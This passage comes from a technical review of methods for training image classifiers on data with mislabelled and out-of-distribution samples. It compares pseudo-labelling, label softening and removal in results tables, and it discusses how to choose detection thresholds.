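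The averages hide large differences between sources of OOD inputs. With 30% of the labels wrong, NOODLE accepted only 1.8% of house numbers but 57.5% of Places365 scenes. A simpler noise-robust loss accepted fewer of the scenes (51.6%). Al Azad and Ibrahim do not test CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100 images, so there is no evidence that NOODLE helps with near-OOD inputs.

The remainders might also serve as a score for training samples, since an OOD sample may not fit the main directions of the known classes. Al Azad and Ibrahim don't try this. The score would have to be computed early in training, because the extra loss shrinks the remainders over time and could move OOD samples closer to the known classes. Even at the start, an image of a leopard might have a small remainder if the directions that describe cats describe it just as well.

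## What detection errors cost the trained classifier

How much a detection error harms the classifier depends on how the training method then treats the sample. The table assumes a common scheme in which a sample judged clean keeps its label, one judged mislabelled gets a pseudo-label from the network, and one judged OOD is excluded from the classification loss.

| True kind | Judged clean | Judged mislabelled | Judged OOD |
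|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | correct | the pseudo-label may be wrong | a good sample is lost |
| Mislabelled | the network trains on a wrong label | correct, if the pseudo-label is right | a correctable sample is lost |
| OOD | the network trains on a label that cannot be right | the network trains on a guess that cannot be right | correct |

Discarding a clean sample does little harm to the classifier if the dataset has thousands like it. The harm is much greater if the detector discards most samples of a rare kind, such as hairless cats, because the network then has few left to learn from. Discarding a mislabelled sample wastes an image, but the classifier is usually still better off than if it had trained on the wrong label.

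Replacing a clean sample's label with a pseudo-label mainly does damage when the sample is hard to classify. Suppose a strict loss cut-off flags an image of a cat to which the network gives 0.6 for "cat". The top class is still "cat", so the label stays the same. But if the network gives a hairless cat 0.9 for "dog", that prediction both causes the image to be flagged and changes its correct label to "dog".

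When an OOD image is judged mislabelled, relabelling it replaces one wrong label with another. But the new labels follow appearance, so many lighthouses may all be labelled "ship". The network can learn this pattern as a rule without memorising each image.

### How a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself

SNCF, the method that clusters contrastive features, makes a pseudo-label by averaging the predictions for two views of an image, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. Squaring makes the target more certain than the averaged prediction. Suppose an image of a lighthouse gets 0.4 for "frog" and 0.3 for each of two other classes. Its pseudo-label gives "frog" 0.47. If the network fits each target before the method computes the next, "frog" rises to 0.61, 0.83 and then 0.98. After these four rounds, a filter that looks for uncertain predictions would miss the image,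 even though the network has learned nothing new about it.

This is called confirmation bias. PLS tries to limit it with its pseudo-loss, which gives uncertain pseudo-labels a low weight w. PLS uses pseudo-labels in both the ordinary classification loss and a contrastive loss that pulls images with the same label together. When w is low, the contrastive loss matches the image mainly with its own altered copy and hardly at all with the guessed class. The table gives the test accuracy (%) that Albert and colleagues measured on two versions of CIFAR-100 and on CNWL.

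| Version | 40% mislabelled | 20% mislabelled, 40% OOD | CNWL, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.3 | 59.5 | 46.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | 74.5 | 69.2 | 55.1 |
| Pseudo-labels with w | 75.6 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| Pseudo-labels and contrastive loss | 76.2 | 70.1 | 58.6 |
| The same, with w in both losses | 77.4 | 72.2 | 59.9 |
| The same, with w in the classification loss only | 77.8 | 69.1 | 57.8 |

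(The paper gives the OOD share in the middle column as 20% in one place and 40% in another. The 40% is almost certainly right, because the first row matches an earlier mixup result for that mix.)

Correction with unfiltered pseudo-labels adds 8 to 10 points, even where many of the relabelled images must be OOD. Filtering the classification loss adds at most another point. Filtering matters much more for the contrastive loss. Leaving that loss unfiltered loses 3.1 points with OOD noise and 2.1 on CNWL, but nothing when all the bad samples are mislabelled. Forcing an OOD image into a class seems to do more harm when the loss acts directly on the features.

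Wrong pseudo-labels also make later detection worse. With the filter on, the training loss became better at finding bad samples in later epochs. In the experiment, the pseudo-loss was about as good as plain confidence at spotting wrong pseudo-labels, although the paper's introduction calls it superior. Its practical advantage is that its values form two groups, so a mixture model can set the cut-off. All the scores became worse at recognising wrong pseudo-labels as training went on, so a filter has to work early.

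### Softening, removing or reusing OOD images

DSOS keeps OOD images in the classification loss but flattens their labels. If b is the label after any correction and v runs from 0 for a sample that is certainly OOD to 1 for one that is certainly not, the new label is

y′_k = exp(v b_k/α) / (exp(v b_1/α) + … + exp(v b_K/α))

with α = 0.05. For 100 classes, the labelled class keeps a weight of 0.996 at v = 0.5, 0.36 at v = 0.2 and 0.07 at v = 0.1. At v = 0 every class gets 0.01. The label keeps more than half its weight until v falls below 0.23, so a mild false alarm on a clean image costs almost nothing. Discarding the image would cost all of it.

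Albert and colleagues tested relabelling and softening separately on CIFAR-100, with ImageNet32 pictures as the OOD images. The table gives the best test accuracy in per cent.

| OOD / mislabelled | Relabelling only | Softening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 68.1 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| 40% / 20% | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| 60% / 20% | 46.1 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| 40% / 40% | 40.9 | 42.5 | 43.7 |

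In the first row, adding softening to relabelling raised accuracy from 68.09% to 70.54%. The experiment did not test discarding the OOD images, so some or all of the gain may come from removing their original labels rather than from the softened labels that replace them.

*Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* compares removing detected OOD images with reusing them. SNCF sorts these images into clusters of similar pictures. Its contrastive loss then pulls together images from the same cluster, as it does images of the same class, in the hope of learning better low-level features. The next table shows results for CIFAR-100 with 40% OOD and 20% mislabelled samples. "Weak" detection clusters the raw contrastive features, and "better" detection adds the spectral step.

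| Detection | Treatment | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mixup only | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Weak | remove OOD | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Weak | relabel mislabelled | 57.0 | 55.4 |
| Weak | both | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Better | remove OOD | 60.9 | 54.1 |
| Better | relabel mislabelled | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Better | both | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Better, with contrastive loss | relabel, remove OOD | 64.5 | 64.0 |
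| Better, with contrastive loss | relabel, reuse OOD | 65.2 | 64.4 |

Reusing the OOD images beats removing them by only 0.7 points at the best epoch and 0.4 at the last. Most of the benefit of the contrastive loss remains without this reuse. *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* reports that the loss raised accuracy from 59.5% to 62.8% even with no noise handling.

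In the rows above those two, going from weak to better detection hardly changes the result of removing OOD images (0.2 points), but it improves relabelling by 4.4 points. With weak detection, relabelling lowers the best accuracy below that of mixup alone. It still helps at the last epoch, presumably because it slows memorisation. A method that relabels images therefore needs a much better detector than one that only removes them.

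### How much harm OOD images do

Replacing a clean training image with an OOD one also shrinks the clean set. A detector can remove the OOD image, but it can't restore the clean one. Results from these experiments are easy to confuse with results from studies that add OOD images to a full clean set, which measure only the effect of the added images.

*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* mostly adds out-of-distribution pictures to the training data without removing any clean samples. Each training step combined 128 CIFAR-10 images with 128 pictures from a large outside collection, from which the researchers had removed everything that belonged to a CIFAR class. Adding large numbers of these pictures did no harm when the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, as the first section noted, and it improved accuracy when 40% of the labels were flipped. The researchers'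 explanation is that fitting the outside pictures takes up capacity that the network would otherwise use to memorise the flipped labels. The network did fit those labels more slowly when the pictures were added.

Half of every batch was OOD whatever the size of the collection, so each OOD image came up less often when the collection was larger. With 300,000 images, each one appears about once every six passes through CIFAR-10, so the network has little chance to memorise its label. When a network trains on a web crawl, by contrast, every OOD image appears once per epoch.

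The method built on this finding draws a new random label for each OOD image in every epoch. With half the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 82.5%. The random labels average out to a uniform label, so the method resembles DSOS's softening, but its benefit seems to come from the labels constantly changing. When 40% of the labels were flipped, changing labels reached 86.3%, while a fixed uniform target reached 78.1%, barely above the 77.9% of ordinary training. The method still requires knowing which images are OOD, so its results are not an argument against detecting them.

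The same paper also replaced 40% of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary training then reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 77.9% when 40% of the labels were flipped, so OOD images did less harm than wrong labels. Some methods for noisy labels did worse than ordinary training on the data with OOD images. One that corrects the loss with an estimated noise matrix reached 85.5%. Co-teaching, which selects samples by low loss, reached 89.9%.

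*Forget or Fine-tune?* appears to go much further. It tests machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of bad samples from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. On CIFAR-10, retraining without the OOD images lowered accuracy from 95.11% to 93.77% with 30% OOD noise, and to 90.98% with 60%. The paper concludes that the OOD images still contribute to the features, and that in this case it may be best not to unlearn at all.

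The reported accuracies don't fit either description of how the dataset was built. According to the methods section, OOD images replace CIFAR-10 images. At 60% noise, the network trained on the noisy data would then have had only 20,000 clean images, yet it matched the accuracy of a network trained on all 50,000. It also scored exactly the same at 30% noise. According to the results section, the OOD images were added and every CIFAR-10 image kept its correct label. Removing the OOD images would then leave the full clean set, and retraining should give about 95% accuracy.

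The noisy network probably trained on more clean images than the retrained one. If so, the gap is mostly due to the missing clean images, not the OOD images. Another result suggests a problem with the data. With 30% mislabelled and 30% OOD samples, removing both should also leave 20,000 clean images, but retraining gave only 75.64%. The comparison is weak evidence for keeping OOD samples until someone repeats it with the same clean images for both networks.

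The SNCF table is a fairer test because removing OOD images keeps the clean ones, except those flagged by mistake. Removal gained 1.3 points at the best epoch and 0.9 at the last, although 40% of the dataset was OOD. Relabelling half as many mislabelled samples gained 1.9 points at the best epoch and 5.7 at the last, partly because it left more correctly labelled images to train on. So the findings conflict less than they seem to. OOD images with random labels do modest harm to accuracy, which limits how much removing them can help.

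Memorising random labels does not always reduce test accuracy. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, with another 1,400 pictures of automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles. Large, deep networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label, and stayed close to it afterwards. The results were broadly similar when the randomly labelled pictures were extra cats and dogs instead of automobiles, though some networks got slightly worse. In that version, however, about half of the random labels were correct by chance, so only about 10% of the training set was mislabelled.

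The experiment compares early and late stages of the same training run rather than training with and without the automobiles, so the random labels could still have lowered accuracy from the start.

*Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space*, however, reports that OOD samples clearly lower accuracy on CIFAR80N when 80% of the labels in the known classes are wrong. If the comparison only leaves out the 20 unknown classes, both versions contain all the known-class images, so lost clean data can't explain the drop in accuracy. Perhaps OOD samples do more harm when the network has so few correct labels to learn from.

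Nearly all of these experiments give OOD images labels unrelated to their content. The 2021 paper warns that images resembling the class they are labelled as may behave differently, and may even help. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (2023) describes "class expansion", in which adding suitable OOD images to a known class improves learning of that class. Its method adds such images to the known classes and uses the remaining OOD images to mark the boundaries between classes. A leopard labelled "cat" could help a network learn features such as fur and whiskers, but the network would then also classify leopards as cats, which is a problem if it will encounter leopards in use.

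### A theoretical comparison

In *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, Feng and colleagues prove that OOD noise raises classification error less than mislabelling does. They compare two images that are equally likely to appear and equally likely to have a wrong label, and assume that each almost certainly belongs to one class. The result holds both for a network that reproduces the label frequencies and for one that memorises individual labels.

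Most of this follows from the theorem's definition of error, which counts only mistakes on known classes. An OOD leopard classified as a cat therefore adds almost nothing to the error, while a cat classified as a dog counts in full. The proof also changes the labels of one image at a time and holds everything else fixed. But an OOD image can lower accuracy on known classes only through its effect on how the network classifies other images, by using up capacity or shifting shared features. The theorem omits this effect, so it does not establish how much harm many OOD images do.

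### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a sample is bad with probability q. Let H be the harm of keeping a bad sample and L the loss from flagging a clean one. Flagging is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)L, which means that q must exceed

L / (L + H)

If losing a clean sample harms the classifier three times as much as keeping a bad one, the detector should flag only samples at least 75% likely to be bad. If the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%, as in DivideMix.

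PLS accepts a sample as clean only if the mixture model gives it a probability of at least 95%, so it flags anything that is more than 5% likely to be bad. That makes sense if a false alarm costs no more than 1/19 as much as a miss. The figure is less extreme than it looks, because PLS relabels what it flags and many clean samples get their own label back. For 80% random label errors, Albert and colleagues lowered the requirement to 50%. They don't give a reason, but a network trained on such data is a poor source of new labels, which makes false alarms more expensive. (The probabilities from a mixture model are rough, so none of these cut-offs is exact.)

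Clean recall should come first when the method discards what it flags, when some classes are small, when the clean samples at risk are unusual, or when most bad samples are OOD images with scattered labels, which do little harm. In the comparison of PLS with the separating plane, the plane had better recalls but led to a worse classifier, an example of the harm done by getting this priority wrong.

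Noise recall matters more when many samples from one class are mislabelled as the same other class, because the network can learn such errors as a rule, and when the method can repair false alarms by relabelling or softening. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, accuracy rose steadily as the method unlearned more of the randomly mislabelled samples, from 25% to 100%. On Food-101N, where the noise is real, retraining without the images marked as wrong raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2% in a single run. Neither test included clean samples flagged by mistake, so they show the benefit of higher noise recall but not the harm from false alarms.

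Favouring noise recall also makes sense when the classifier will encounter unfamiliar images in use. OOD training images can weaken its ability to recognise new OOD inputs while its accuracy stays high (see the section on misjudged samples). A threshold chosen by accuracy alone will then let too many OOD images into the training set.

A three-way method also needs a second cut-off for accepting a pseudo-label. The SNCF results suggest making it strict, since weak detection hurt relabelling far more than it hurt removal. Samples that pass neither test can still go into the contrastive loss without a class. To set the first cut-off on a new crawl, one could check about 100 images just above it by hand. The share that turn out to be bad is a direct estimate of q.
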